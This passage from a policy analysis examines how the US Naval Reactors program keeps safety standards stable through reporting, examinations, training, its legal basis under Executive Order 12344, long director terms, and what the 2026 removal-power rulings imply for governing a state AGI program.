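The threshold for a formal report was low. Ships and sites had to report departures from normal operating conditions, including unexpected behavior by equipment or people, and a problem in training or paperwork could also qualify. Most of the reports that Congress's auditors read in 1991 involved problems such as blown fuses, loose wires and trainees' mistakes. Ships and sites reviewed events too minor for a formal report locally, and inspectors later checked those reviews.

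After an event, managers quickly gathered the people involved for a meeting, called a critique, to establish what had happened without assigning blame. For the most significant events, senior managers usually held a separate meeting on the underlying causes. The report then classified each cause under procedures, material, personnel or design. If a worn part failed and the operator responded badly, for instance, the report could list both material and personnel, and each would need a correction.

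The ship or site proposed its own remedy, and engineers at headquarters reviewed it. Someone then had to track the remedy and check later whether it had worked. The program calls this closed-loop correction. Other ships and sites received the report too, so a fault on one submarine could lead to repairs on the rest.

Future captains learned this way of thinking in two lectures. One instructor talked about megacuries of radioactivity, the scale of a catastrophe, and the next talked about picocuries, which are a billion billion times smaller. The point was that a crew that worries about amounts as small as picocuries should never have to deal with a release on the scale of megacuries.

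That is not always true. Before an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the company had taken its low rate of personal injuries as a sign that the plant was safe. But slips and falls reveal little about the condition of a refinery's equipment. Naval Reactors is less likely to make this error because its reports cover the behavior of the plant and its operators as well as injuries, but it still depends on honest reporting. If a crew invents a chemistry reading, as Hampton's did, no deviation appears and the loop never starts.

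### Letters, calls and inspectors

The director also received private letters from people throughout the program. They came on a schedule, whether or not anything had gone wrong:

| Writer | Frequency in 2003 |
|---|---|
| Heads of field offices and their technical assistants | Every two weeks |
| General managers of the main contractors | Every two weeks |
| Many of the managers just below them | Every four weeks |
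| Captains of ships in operation | Every three months |
| Captains of ships in maintenance | Every month |

The heads of field offices and contractors also spoke privately with the director at least every two weeks. With so many sources, the director could compare a shipyard's explanation of a delay with the account of the program's own representative there. To keep the letters from becoming secret accusations, anyone who wrote from a field office or contractor also had to discuss the subject with the headquarters engineers responsible for it.

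Rickover had been stricter about keeping the letters independent. Duncan writes that the head of a field office did not see an assistant's report until the assistant had signed it. The head could add comments or cross out a minor paragraph, but could not change a word, and anything crossed out had to stay legible. Rickover was suspicious of a report that listed no problems, because its author might not have been looking for them.

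The sources disagree about how many people reported directly to the director. NASA counted 25 inside headquarters and about 40 with the field offices and main contractors. Three months later, Bowman told Congress there were about 50, including representatives at shipyards, laboratories and major suppliers. The two probably used different definitions of a direct report. In 1980, Rickover had 19 engineers reporting to him and took scheduled calls from another 16 to 20 people every weekday. Management textbooks at the time advised a limit of five or six direct reports.

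Naval Reactors' field representatives were to tell a contractor what was wrong but not how to fix it, because a contractor who followed their advice could blame Naval Reactors for the result. In Rickover's time, they and their families could not socialize with the contractor's people. Representatives could also stop unsafe work, though they seldom needed to. At Shippingport, a civilian power station in Pennsylvania that Rickover's office oversaw, government representatives stood watch in the control room for 25 years and had to shut the plant down only twice, both times in 1958.

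Headquarters also ran larger inspections. About every two years, some 20 of its senior people audited each nuclear shipyard, and the director presented the findings. The auditors included the engineers who had written the requirements, so they could see whether their rules made sense on a shop floor. Before the team arrived, the shipyard had to write an honest account of its weaknesses. It lost credit for any problem it had missed that the auditors found, which gave managers a reason to look for problems themselves.

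### Examining the crews

In the early years, engineers from headquarters tested the crews themselves. By 1964 there were too many ships for this, and Rickover reluctantly let boards of officers from the nuclear fleet take over most of the testing. He kept the right to choose every board member and received a copy of every report. Headquarters still tested the crew of each new ship before its reactor first started up, and the director personally approved the startup.

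By 2003, a Nuclear Propulsion Examining Board visited each ship about once a year for two or three days. It had four to seven members, including at least one former captain. The board gave written tests to the whole engineering department, reviewed its records, interviewed some of the crew and watched them respond to simulated emergencies. The results went to the ship's commanders and, separately, to Naval Reactors, so a squadron could not hide a bad grade.

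Duncan describes one examination of a missile submarine. The examiners synchronized their watches and spread out through the engine room to time the crew's response to drills, including a sudden reactor shutdown. The senior examiner crawled through the lowest compartments with a flashlight. Afterward the board reconstructed the sequence of events from its notes, because it would have been unfair to fail a sailor who had acted correctly on a mistaken order. Examiners who disagreed about a grade had to argue it out. The board finished its report well past midnight.

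Ships usually knew about an examination months ahead, although a ship with a poor record might get only 48 hours' notice. A crew could therefore prepare, and a good grade may reflect its best week more than its usual performance. The examiners also came from the same small community as the people they tested. They knew what to look for, but they may have been less likely than outsiders to question habits that everyone in the nuclear fleet shared.

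Between these visits, most ships gave their operators a written test at least once a month. Operators also had to requalify every two years, except the captain, the executive officer and the engineer, who ran the training.

### Choosing and training people

Rickover interviewed every officer who wanted to enter the program, and his successors did the same. Around 1980 a candidate first interviewed with three senior engineers for about 20 minutes each, then with Rickover. By 2003 officer candidates for the fleet interviewed with at least two engineers and then with the director, who made the final decision. Candidates for the headquarters staff went through a similar process. The Navy chose ordinary enlisted recruits by their school records and aptitude tests, and the director did not interview them.

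Rickover's own interviews were notorious. The engineers had already tested a candidate's technical knowledge, so he checked whether the candidate could think quickly and answer an unexpected question honestly. He might ask whether a young man was engaged and, if so, who had proposed. Duncan defends the method as a way to find qualities that a reactor operator needs. The foreword to the same book calls the interviews unfair and destructive, and says their real purpose was to assert Rickover's dominance.

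It also points out that the people Rickover turned down were as strong as those he accepted, since both groups had passed the earlier screening. If so, the final interview may have done little to improve the quality of the officers selected. But it meant that every officer in the nuclear fleet had met the person in charge, and that he could not later blame anyone else for choosing them.

New engineers at headquarters spent much of their first two years in training. In Bowman's time they took an introductory course lasting several months, then spent two weeks at a working training reactor, six months in a graduate-level course at Bettis and three weeks in a shipyard. More seminars followed over the next half year. In 1980, the Bettis course had more than 560 hours of classes, with about two hours of study for every hour of lecture. Even the program's head of public communications had technical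 training.

Before joining the fleet, officers and sailors spent about six months studying theory and another six learning to run an actual reactor on shore. Around 1980, roughly a tenth of the officers failed. The rest had to qualify again on their own ship's plant.

Training continued throughout a career, and much of it was about accidents at other organizations. Since 1996 the Knolls laboratory had run a three-hour seminar on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. The night before the launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer had argued against it. The seminar drew on a book by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who showed how NASA gradually came to accept damage to the seals as normal because earlier flights had survived it.

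An expert on materials first explained the failure and the events that led up to it, and the group then discussed how managers could have drawn out the objections. By May 2003, more than 5,000 people in the program had taken the seminar. NASA's own managers attended the 143rd session that month, three and a half months after losing a second shuttle, Columbia. The subject suits an organization with a clean record because a long run of successes had misled NASA.

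### Procedures, margins and fees

Detailed written procedures cover every aspect of operation on ships and at training reactors. Operators must follow a procedure to the letter, but if it does not fit the conditions, they must stop and have it corrected rather than improvise or carry on with a step they can see is wrong. Bowman called this "verbatim-but not blind" compliance. He also expected "forceful backup", meaning that even a junior sailor should speak up when a senior one makes a mistake.

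The rule works only if the procedures are good and people can meet them. NASA contrasted Naval Reactors with its own shuttle program, which set ambitious requirements and then let managers sign waivers when a design fell short. Naval Reactors tried to set achievable requirements and almost never waive them. If many people asked for the same exception, Naval Reactors was more likely to conclude that the requirement was too narrow and rewrite it. This keeps the rules credible, but someone has to notice when a rewrite reduces safety.

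Rickover's engineers also left large margins in the design. Rickover explained in 1979 that they planned for the worst credible conditions instead of average ones, chose materials with a known history, and built a full prototype on land before sending a new plant to sea. He resisted pressure to trade these margins for performance. He calculated that removing 100 tons of radiation shielding from a typical submarine would make it only 2 percent lighter but increase the crew's exposure tenfold.

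Rickover's conservative approach to design did not include every possible safety device. He preferred simple systems that relied mainly on trained operators, with little automatic control. The first prototype, in Idaho, had so many automatic safety interlocks that it would not stay running, so he had some of them disabled. The program also limited alarms to those that required an operator's response. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, more than 50 alarms were already active before the accident, and about 100 more went off when it began.

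The laboratory contracts were also conservative. In 2003 the companies that ran Bettis and Knolls received their costs plus a fixed fee. They got no performance bonus for finishing early or cutting costs, so they had little financial reason to play down a problem. Their main incentive was to do well enough to keep the contract. The drawback is that a fixed fee doesn't reward efficiency, and the government pays for overruns.

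This arrangement did not cover the whole program. Key component suppliers usually worked for a fixed price, which lets a company keep whatever it saves, and shipbuilders had incentives on both cost and schedule. The program relied more on inspection in these cases. Handpicked government inspectors at critical suppliers took their technical direction from Naval Reactors instead of their own agency.

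### What has changed since 2003

The regime's basic structure is still in place. Headquarters sets the technical requirements and keeps representatives in the field, according to the program's 2025 booklet. Officer candidates go to Washington for technical interviews and a final interview with the director, and ships' crews face the reactor safeguards examination. The Navy's contract for the laboratories has a fixed fee.

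The internal paperwork is harder to check from outside. Concurrence, the director's copies and the private letters probably continue in some form, since they lasted from Rickover's time to Bowman's. But the public evidence for how they work is more than 20 years old, and the details may well have changed now that so much correspondence is electronic.

A change in who runs the two laboratories bears directly on the independence of their technical advice. In 2003 Bechtel ran Bettis and a Lockheed Martin subsidiary ran Knolls. When one laboratory led a design, the other reviewed it, and headquarters could ask either for a second opinion. Bechtel took over both in 2009 and Fluor replaced it in 2018, so engineers at the two sites now work for the same company, though they can still disagree.

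## What does the law protect, and how did it come about?

Congress has protected a single office with authority in two departments and the power to set its own rules. No law requires the practices that office has adopted, such as the pink copies, the concurrence lists and the director's interviews. Rickover put the office together in the late 1940s, mostly by his own maneuvering, and for more than thirty years it depended on him and his supporters in Congress. The government gave it a firm legal basis only after deciding to replace him.

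### Two posts for one captain

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave reactor research and development to the new, civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), while the Navy continued to design, build and operate its own ships, so neither could produce a nuclear submarine alone.

Rickover had gone to Oak Ridge in 1946 as the senior member of a small Navy group. He described what he did there in a 1954 speech to the Naval Postgraduate School, which Yang reprints in *Rickover and Policy Entrepreneurship*. The managers at Oak Ridge had scattered the Navy people among unrelated jobs. He got them assigned to him, gave each one a specialty, and had them send a technical report every two weeks to the Bureau of Ships, the part of the Navy that designed and bought ships. Both the writers and the officers whose support a submarine would need learned the subject from these reports. When the AEC canceled Oak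 Ridge's experimental power reactor, the group steered the people working on it toward a submarine reactor "without the Washington authorities realizing it".

According to a U.S. Naval Academy chronology, Rickover wrote to the head of the bureau in June 1947 to argue for keeping the group together, but the Navy split it up when it returned to Washington. He then needed a signed paper authorizing the work, which he called a "hunting license". He drafted a letter stating that the Navy should pursue a nuclear submarine by the mid-1950s, and Admiral Chester Nimitz, the Chief of Naval Operations, signed it on December 5, 1947, according to War on the Rocks. In his speech, Rickover compared the Navy Department to a car with six brakes, which cannot start until all six passengers let go. To reach Nimitz, he had to go over the heads of some officials who could block the work, which made him unpopular.

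In August 1948, again at Rickover's urging, the Navy set up a nuclear power branch. This put pressure on the AEC, which soon created its own reactor development division. The Navy then ordered Rickover to report for duty there as well. According to the Naval Submarine League, the AEC established a Naval Reactors Branch in 1949 with Rickover at its head. He estimated that getting the AEC post had taken "about one year of politicking".

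The program's *dual authority* means that one person heads its units in two departments and reports to both. Rickover believed in 1954 that this was the first time a single group had acted for both a military and a civilian agency, and he expected others to follow.

### How each post helped in the other

The AEC post brought money and laboratories. Inside the Defense Department, a budget request had to pass through about three offices, any of which could refuse or cut it, before it reached the president's budget staff. At the AEC, it needed only the approval of the five commissioners. The AEC paid for almost everything in the early years, and in 1954 it still supplied about 75 percent of the research and development funds. It also owned the Bettis and Knolls laboratories and let both work almost entirely on naval reactors.

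Rickover told his audience that when one agency's rules forbade a piece of work, the other's generally allowed it. This was useful for building a submarine quickly, but it is less reassuring as a way to oversee a dangerous technology, because a person with two sets of rules can pick the looser one. In effect, both agencies were trusting Rickover not to do that where safety was concerned.

Rickover was an engineering officer with no authority over the officers who ran ships at sea, but his AEC post gave him influence over them. The AEC was responsible for reactor safety, and he argued that he could not meet that responsibility unless he trained the people who would operate the reactors and interviewed officers to judge whether they could handle the training. The Navy's personnel bureau eventually agreed to nominate candidates and let Rickover choose among them. From then on, as Duncan puts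 it, nobody could hope to command a nuclear ship unless Rickover had accepted him. When fleet officers took over the examination of crews in the 1960s, his staff also used the AEC's mandate to keep the examining boards under his control.

Rickover's Navy role also gave him leverage at the AEC. His rank there was modest, and in 1957 he headed one of six technical branches in a single division, but he also represented the Navy, which was the customer. He had expected the early submarine study at Oak Ridge to end unless the Navy decided it wanted a submarine and convinced the AEC of its importance. Once the Navy formally asked for one, the AEC had a reason to keep funding the work.

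Dual authority continued after the agencies that created it were gone. The Navy dissolved the Bureau of Ships in 1966. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and moved its reactor work to a new energy research agency, then in 1977 to the Department of Energy. According to Duncan, the laws that created both successors specifically kept naval propulsion under civilian control, because Rickover had asked allies in Congress to protect the program from the military. His staff also checked job descriptions for wording that might reduce his authority.

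### Congress saves a career and an administration ends it

A Navy captain who failed to make admiral had to retire after 30 years. Rickover was close to that limit in 1953, two years before the Nautilus went to sea. The Navy had room to promote only about 5 percent of its captains, so many capable officers left this way, but the foreword to Duncan's book describes Rickover's case as an attempt by fellow engineers to get rid of him. The Senate withheld its routine approval of the Navy's list of new admirals, so nobody on the list could advance. Navy Secretary Robert Anderson broke the deadlock by ordering a special selection board, which chose Rickover.

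Congress went on protecting Rickover. It secured his promotion to vice admiral in 1958 and stopped the Navy from retiring him in January 1964, when regulations required him to retire. After that he needed a new appointment every two years, which he received for 18 years. In December 1973 Congress forced his promotion to full admiral.

Much of this support came from results. Members of Congress could see that the ships worked, and they doubted that a Navy that moved its officers to new posts every few years could keep up the engineering. Rickover also cultivated them. The foreword calls Congress the real source of his power and notes that he treated its members with a deference he never showed the Navy or industry.

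Rickover knew he had so many enemies that even a small reactor accident would probably end his career, which gave him a personal reason to keep the reactors safe. The arrangement was much worse at dealing with his decline. The foreword describes a man who became more unpredictable every year, ignored his failing powers and eliminated each possible successor. As long as Congress supported him, the Navy could do little except wait.

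The administration eventually removed Rickover without a vote or a finding of fault. At the end of 1981, Navy Secretary John Lehman announced that it would not reappoint Rickover, who was about to turn 82, and gave "actuarial" reasons. The Navy and the Energy Department agreed on a successor, Kinnaird McKee, a submarine officer whom Rickover had selected for the program in the 1950s. McKee took over on February 1, 1982, the day President Reagan issued Order 12344. The timing suggests that the administration wanted to remove Rickover but keep the program he had built.

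### What the order requires

The order's stated purpose is to preserve the program's "basic structure, policies, and practices" (Reagan Library, 1982). Most of its ten short sections describe the director's job.

The order requires the same person to head the program's units in both departments. That person must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion, but may be a civilian or an active or retired naval officer. This rules out appointing a political ally who knows nothing about reactors. The requirement also fits Rickover's view, from the 1954 speech, that there is "no such thing as a pure administrator".

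The requirement is loose, however, because it sets no specific degree or years of experience, and nobody is assigned to decide whether a candidate qualifies. By January 1982 the program had trained more than 8,400 officers, so an administration that wanted a pliable director would have had many people to consider.

The Secretary of the Navy and the Secretary of Energy each appoint the director for their own department, and both need the president's approval. The Navy secretary's request also goes through the Secretary of Defense. The order doesn't mention the Senate, but an officer who becomes director must be nominated for the rank of admiral, and the Senate votes on that promotion. McKee had been director for at least a month when the Senate confirmed his.

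A director's term is eight years, unless the two secretaries agree to end or extend it. Rickover, by comparison, had to renew his appointment every two years after 1964. Any eight-year period includes two presidential elections, so a director who serves a full term will often work for more than one president. Rickover had long argued for this kind of continuity. He told the Postgraduate School that it was futile to expect someone to take charge of a highly technical project, leave after two or three years and really contribute anything.

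The longest sections list the director's responsibilities, from research and design through construction, operation and refueling to the "ultimate disposition" of a reactor. This is often called cradle-to-grave responsibility. The director is also responsible for reactor safety, training, purchasing, budgets and public information. Most of the list appears twice, once for each department, and neither version puts the director in command of a ship. The main difference is that the director directly supervises the laboratories on the Energy side and the technical work on propulsion on the Navy side.

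One item in the list requires the director to concur in the selection, training, qualification and assignment of the people who supervise, operate or maintain naval reactors. This put into law the power over officers that Rickover had drawn from the AEC's safety mandate.

In the Navy, the director reports to the Chief of Naval Operations and has direct access to the secretary of the Navy. In the Energy Department, the order had the director report to the secretary of energy through an assistant secretary, but also gave the director direct access to the secretary. A director can therefore take a safety concern to the head of either department, even if the officials in between don't want to hear it. The order does not give the director the same access to the president.

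The order also sets no radiation limit, has no rule on concurrence or written dissent, and guarantees no budget or number of staff. Although its stated purpose includes preserving the program's practices, none of its ten sections names them. It protects the director's power to keep or drop such practices, so McKee could have ended the interviews or the pink copies without breaking it.

### How the order became law

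On October 19, 1984, Congress took away the president's power to revoke the order unilaterally. One sentence in a defense authorization act enacted that day provides that the order's provisions "shall remain in force until changed by law", and a new executive order is not a law in this sense.

The next change came in October 1999, when Congress created the NNSA and put Naval Reactors inside it. *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors*, a section of that law in the U.S. Code, makes the director one of the NNSA's deputy administrators. The director now reports to the Energy Secretary through the NNSA's administrator instead of an assistant secretary, but keeps direct access to the secretary. The section leaves the rest of the order in force, again until a law changes it.

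Neighboring sections of the U.S. Code add some protection from the rest of the Energy Department. NNSA employees answer only to the Energy Secretary and the NNSA's own officials. Since October 2000, the secretary has been unable to abolish, merge or alter parts of the NNSA, with limited exceptions.

The 1984 sentence first appeared in the U.S. Code as a note to a section on the Energy Department. In 2003 Congress gathered provisions on the department's defense work into one act, stating that the move changed nothing of substance, and the sentence became section 2511 of Title 50. A law of December 18, 2025 repealed that section, according to the U.S. Code's *50 USC 2511 to 2513*.

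The protection survived the repeal. The same law put an identical sentence into section 6102 of Title 10, the part of the Code that covers the armed forces, under the heading *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025). The 1999 provision remains in Title 50, so two statutes now keep the order in force.

Congress can still change the order by passing an ordinary bill that the president signs, or by overriding a veto with two-thirds of both houses. The protection is therefore weakest when the president's party also controls Congress. Congress protected the order with one sentence in a long defense bill and could undo it the same way, perhaps with little debate.

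Fixing an executive order in law also has the minor drawback that its text goes out of date. The order still describes the director as a deputy assistant secretary in the Energy Department, and only readers who know about the 1999 law will see that this is wrong.

### Where the protection runs out

The two secretaries can end a director's term early if they both agree, but the order doesn't require them to give a reason, hold a hearing or tell Congress. Requiring both to agree protects a director from a single hostile department. A Navy secretary who wanted to repeat what Lehman did without waiting for the term to expire would have to persuade the Secretary of Energy.

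The law does much less to protect a director from a president, because both secretaries serve at the president's pleasure. A president can tell them to end the director's term and replace either one who refuses. Something similar happened in October 1973, when President Nixon wanted to fire Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than do it, and the next official in line fired Cox that evening. The public reaction did Nixon lasting damage. Requiring two secretaries to act can likewise make a removal slower and more conspicuous, but it doesn't prevent one.

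A director who is a serving admiral must also obey the president as commander in chief. A court probably would not force a president to keep an admiral in the post, however much of the eight-year term remained.

The law puts more limits on what a president can do next. The new director would need experience in naval nuclear propulsion, hold both posts and have the same responsibilities. But the order does not provide for an acting director or say who could sue if an appointee plainly lacked the experience.

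| Change | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|
| Repeal the order or split the two posts | Both houses of Congress and the president, or two-thirds of each house |
| End a director's term early | The Secretaries of Energy and the Navy together |
| Appoint a new director | Both secretaries and the president, plus the Senate for an officer's promotion to admiral |
| Cut the program's funds | Congress, usually starting from the president's request |
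| Drop concurrence, the interviews or another internal practice | The director |

Although the program's structure is hard to change, a willing director could change how it works from day to day. An administration that wanted looser standards could therefore get them without changing the order. It could wait for a vacancy, or create one, and choose a qualified director who shared its views.

### Why Congress can't simply forbid removal

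The Supreme Court ruled out most laws that allow an official's removal only for a stated cause, such as neglect of duty, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Congress gave many officials this kind of protection in the twentieth century, and it would strengthen the director's position.

The case began in March 2025, when President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law. The FTC's statute allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Trump did not accuse Slaughter of any. A district court ordered her reinstatement, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the same statute. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed that order 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

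Chief Justice Roberts's majority opinion starts from the Constitution's text, which gives "the executive Power" to one president. On this view, officials who carry out the laws are using the president's power, so the president must be able to dismiss them at will, and voters can then hold the president responsible for those officials' actions. Roberts relied heavily on the First Congress, which in 1789 set up the first departments on the understanding that the president could remove their heads. He also relied on *Myers v. United States*, a 1926 decision about a postmaster in Oregon.

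Justice Sotomayor's dissent, joined by two other justices, disputes the majority's reading of both the text and the history. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), she points out that no provision of the Constitution specifically addresses removal, that early writers held a much wider range of views on it than the majority allows, and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887.

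The majority's case for one accountable president resembles Rickover's case for one accountable engineer. Roberts quotes Alexander Hamilton's warning that having several people in charge tends to "conceal faults and destroy responsibility", and Rickover made the same point with the cartoon of the Tweed Ring. But the two arguments conflict when the president and the engineer disagree about whether a reactor is safe. Roberts also argues that an agency insulated from the president often becomes more dependent on Congress, and Rickover's career is good evidence for that.

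The ruling limits the removal protection Congress could add for the director of Naval Reactors or the leaders of a new program. The director loses no existing protection, because Order 12344 never required cause for removal. The Court had already held in 2020, in a case about the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, that Congress may not give this protection to the sole head of an agency. After *Slaughter*, Congress can't avoid that limit by putting a commission in charge if the commission exercises executive power. A law that let the president remove the leaders of a state AGI effort only for cause would probably be unconstitutional whether the effort had a single head or a commission.

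### Possible exceptions

Someone defending such a law might argue that a laboratory does research and exercises no executive power. The majority left some room for this by declining to define the limits of that power, and the argument might work for a body that only did research and advised Congress. The proposals for a state AGI effort go well beyond that. The FTC powers that the majority called executive were making binding rules, deciding cases against businesses and suing in federal court. A project that could also restrict private AI developers would have powers of this kind, and one that built weapons or intelligence systems would be close to the president's role as commander in chief.

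The Federal Reserve is a clearer exception. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court upheld removal protection for the Fed's governors on the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, because of a "distinct historical tradition". In *Slaughter*, the Court traced that tradition to the country's first two national banks. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes *Cook* as a narrow ruling that the administration had failed to let the governor argue her case. On either reading, *Cook* would be hard to extend to AGI, which has no comparable history.

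The law is less settled for inferior officers, who work under a superior such as a department head. The Court has twice allowed Congress to restrict the removal of certain inferior officers appointed by department heads. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court did not explicitly address them in *Slaughter* and left open whether a president can fire them directly.

The director of Naval Reactors may belong in this group, since two secretaries make the appointment and the director reports to superiors in both departments. If so, it is an open question whether a president could fire the director without going through the secretaries. But the Court had come to describe this exception as covering officers "with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority". The director sets the rules for every naval reactor, from design to disposal, and so hardly fits that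 description. An individual safety reviewer might fit it, although the Congressional Research Service warns that *Slaughter* could also affect the job protections of ordinary civil servants.

### What a new law could still do

Seeking too much protection could leave a program worse off. When the Court has struck down a removal rule, it has usually removed only that clause and left the rest of the statute in force. Suppose Congress gave the head of an AGI project sweeping powers because the same law made the position independent of the president. If a court then struck down the provision for independence, the head would keep those powers but be under the president's control. In a concurring opinion, Justice Gorsuch noted that Congress might need a veto-proof majority to take such powers back, since a president would probably veto the attempt.

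A fixed term appears to be safe as long as the president can end it early. James Madison proposed such a term for the comptroller of the Treasury in 1789, with Senate approval for each new term, and the majority treats his proposal as consistent with its own view. The eight-year term in Order 12344 should therefore survive, and another program could have a similar one.

Congress could also require the president to give notice and reasons before removing an official, as it already does for inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies. But in January 2025, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without the required notice, so such a rule may do little to restrain a determined president.

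Rules about how an agency acts are more promising because they do not limit the president's power to fire people. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Court has never questioned the legitimacy of general procedural rules for agencies. The Service also lists other options, including Senate confirmation of more officials, minimum attendance for board decisions and supermajority votes, but cautions that some of these could keep an agency from acting quickly or at all.

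Some delay may be worthwhile for a dangerous technology. Congress could bar a government laboratory from starting a large training run until its engineers had completed a written safety review. Unlike concurrence at Naval Reactors, which a new director could drop, this requirement would stay in force until Congress changed it. But it could not ensure that the review was good, and the president would still choose, directly or through a secretary, the person who decided whether it was good enough.

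## What kept standards stable as directors and presidents changed?

The law leaves daily practice to the director, so one careless director could have dropped much of Rickover's routine. Yet much of it has lasted under the seven directors who followed him. Directors' long terms helped, but the careers of the people below them probably mattered more.

### Eight directors in 78 years

The years in this table match those in *NR Directors*, a list kept by the Naval Reactors Historical Association, a private group that supports the office's former staff.

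| Director | In office | Years | Presidents | How the term ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyman Rickover | Aug. 1948 – Feb. 1982 | 33.5 | Truman to Reagan (eight) | The administration did not reappoint him |
| Kinnaird McKee | Feb. 1982 – Oct. 1988 | 6.7 | Reagan | Retired |
| Bruce DeMars | Oct. 1988 – Sept. 1996 | 7.9 | Reagan, G.H.W. Bush, Clinton | Retired |
| Frank "Skip" Bowman | Sept. 1996 – Nov. 2004 | 8.1 | Clinton, G.W. Bush | Retired |
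| Kirkland Donald | Nov. 2004 – Nov. 2012 | 8.0 | G.W. Bush, Obama | Retired |
| John Richardson | Nov. 2012 – Aug. 2015 | 2.8 | Obama | Became Chief of Naval Operations |
| James Caldwell | Aug. 2015 – Jan. 2024 | 8.4 | Obama, Trump, Biden | Retired |
| William Houston | Jan. 2024 – | 2.9 so far | Biden, Trump | In office |

Some lists start Rickover's term in February 1949, when he also took up his post at the Atomic Energy Commission.

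The six directors between Rickover and Houston served seven years on average. DeMars left less than a month short of eight years, and McKee retired about 15 months early, after 41 years in the Navy. Only Richardson's term was substantially shortened, because President Obama chose him to lead the Navy.

Richardson's case shows that a promotion can end a director's term with much less controversy than a dismissal. The prospect of promotion might also tempt a director to please the administration. The directorship was the last military post for the other five, so they had less reason to worry about their next job.

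A Senate dispute unrelated to reactors delayed the handover from Caldwell to Houston but didn't leave the post empty. According to Defense Daily's *Houston Confirmed By Senate To Lead Naval Reactors*, Houston was nominated in May 2023, when Senator Tommy Tuberville was blocking all military promotions over a Pentagon policy on travel expenses. The Senate took about six months to confirm Houston, and Caldwell stayed until January 2024, five months past his eight-year term.

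Few other senior officials in either department last this long. Since February 1982 the program has had seven directors, while the country has had 14 Navy secretaries (not counting acting ones), 14 Chiefs of Naval Operations and at least 15 energy secretaries. GAO found in 1994 that political appointees who needed Senate confirmation had served a median of about two years. In 2008 it found that managers of 39 major weapons programs had even shorter stays, averaging about 17 months, less than half of what Pentagon policy called for.

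However, the Navy has also kept a director in place for a long term outside Naval Reactors. Vice Admiral Johnny Wolfe ran Strategic Systems Programs, which is responsible for the Navy's submarine-launched missiles, from 2018 to June 2026, according to Seapower's *Vice Adm. Douglas L. Williams Relieves Vice Adm. Johnny Wolfe Jr* (2026). No equivalent of Order 12344 protected him. The Navy can evidently keep an officer in a technical post for eight years when it wants to, so the order may explain only part of the long terms in the table.

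### Careers below the director

Even a director's eight-year term is short compared with the life of a reactor design. Work on the Columbia-class submarine began in fiscal year 2010, and Houston expects to finish the design of the first ship's reactor in fiscal year 2027. He is the fourth director to oversee the work, so people other than the director have to remember why the engineers made their early choices.

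At headquarters, long-serving staff kept standards stable. Bowman told Congress in 2003 that nearly all his staff had come to Naval Reactors straight from college and that a great many stayed for their whole careers. His section heads averaged more than 25 years in the program, so the average one had joined by about 1978, while Rickover was still in charge, and was still there two decades after he left. A junior engineer who helped design a component might be responsible for it years later, when it was in service on a ship.

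A new director who wanted to abandon concurrence would have faced about two dozen senior engineers who had never worked any other way. A determined director could have overridden them all, but this would have been risky because they knew the technology better than almost anyone who might replace them.

Staff hired straight from college have worked in only one office, so they have little to compare it with. Hiring this way also makes the program vulnerable if they start to leave. Houston still describes a "career-for-life model", but he told senators in April 2026 that it was increasingly hard to compete as an employer because other parts of the economy wanted the same experts. He gave no current figures for length of service, and nearly everyone who worked under Rickover has presumably retired.

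Houston's best example of the value of long careers is the recent refueling of two Los Angeles-class submarines, USS Cheyenne and USS Hampton. The program had not refueled a submarine of this class in nearly 15 years, and the new cores had been in storage for several decades. Written procedures must have helped, but a workforce that turned over every few years would have had no one left who had done the job.

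The directors came from the same small community. Order 12344 requires experience in naval nuclear propulsion, but the Navy has gone further and picked people who had already helped run the program. Donald had served on a Nuclear Propulsion Examining Board and on the director's staff, according to the Naval Reactors Historical Association's *Kirk Donald*. Houston had done both too, and the Department of Energy's *Admiral William J. Houston* lists his staff job as special assistant for personnel and policy. Both men had examined crews against the program's standards long before they became directors and could change those standards.

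Houston is also the first director to have joined the Navy well after Rickover left. He received his commission in 1990, while all his predecessors had theirs by 1982. His term is therefore a better test than earlier terms of whether the habits can outlast everyone who learned them from Rickover.

The laboratories and suppliers helped keep standards stable. Bettis and Knolls are what Bowman called "single-purpose" laboratories, so a new energy secretary with a different research agenda has less reason to redirect them than to redirect a laboratory that works on weapons, climate and computing. The program also buys its heavy components from very few firms, so its engineers deal with the same companies for decades. This preserves skills that no other customer pays for, but it leaves the program without an alternative if one of those firms declines.

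### Demand, money and friends in Congress

The Navy has continued to need reactors, though far fewer of them. When DeMars took over in 1988, the fleet had 176 reactor plants on more than 150 ships and submarines, according to the Naval Reactors Historical Association. The number has since fallen by nearly half. Congress paid for very few new submarines in the 1990s. The standards survived this contraction, which might have left a program with less support short of money.

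Some of that support was for shipyards. In the 1990s the Clinton administration wanted to build the next class of attack submarine only at Electric Boat, but Congress insisted on keeping Newport News involved too. Members of Congress had good reason to protect jobs in their states, and because those jobs depended on a nuclear fleet, the program had broader support than reactor safety alone would have attracted.

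The support has limits. For fiscal year 2014, Congress gave Naval Reactors about $150 million, or roughly 12 percent, less than the administration had requested. Houston's largest construction project, a spent fuel facility in Idaho, still has what he called "challenges", and he warned that it would need its full 2027 request to stay on track.

The April 2026 hearing illustrates the relationship. The transcript, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Energy's Atomic Energy Defense Activities* (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026), records only two senators present, Republican Deb Fischer and Angus King, an independent who sits with the Democrats. They asked Houston about fuel supplies, the AUKUS agreement to help Australia acquire nuclear submarines, and training simulators. Both were friendly, and neither asked about accidents, near misses or radiation.

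A clean record partly explains that, and the senators also had two other officials to question in the same session. But this kind of bipartisan trust does more to protect a program's budget than to reveal whether its standards have slipped.

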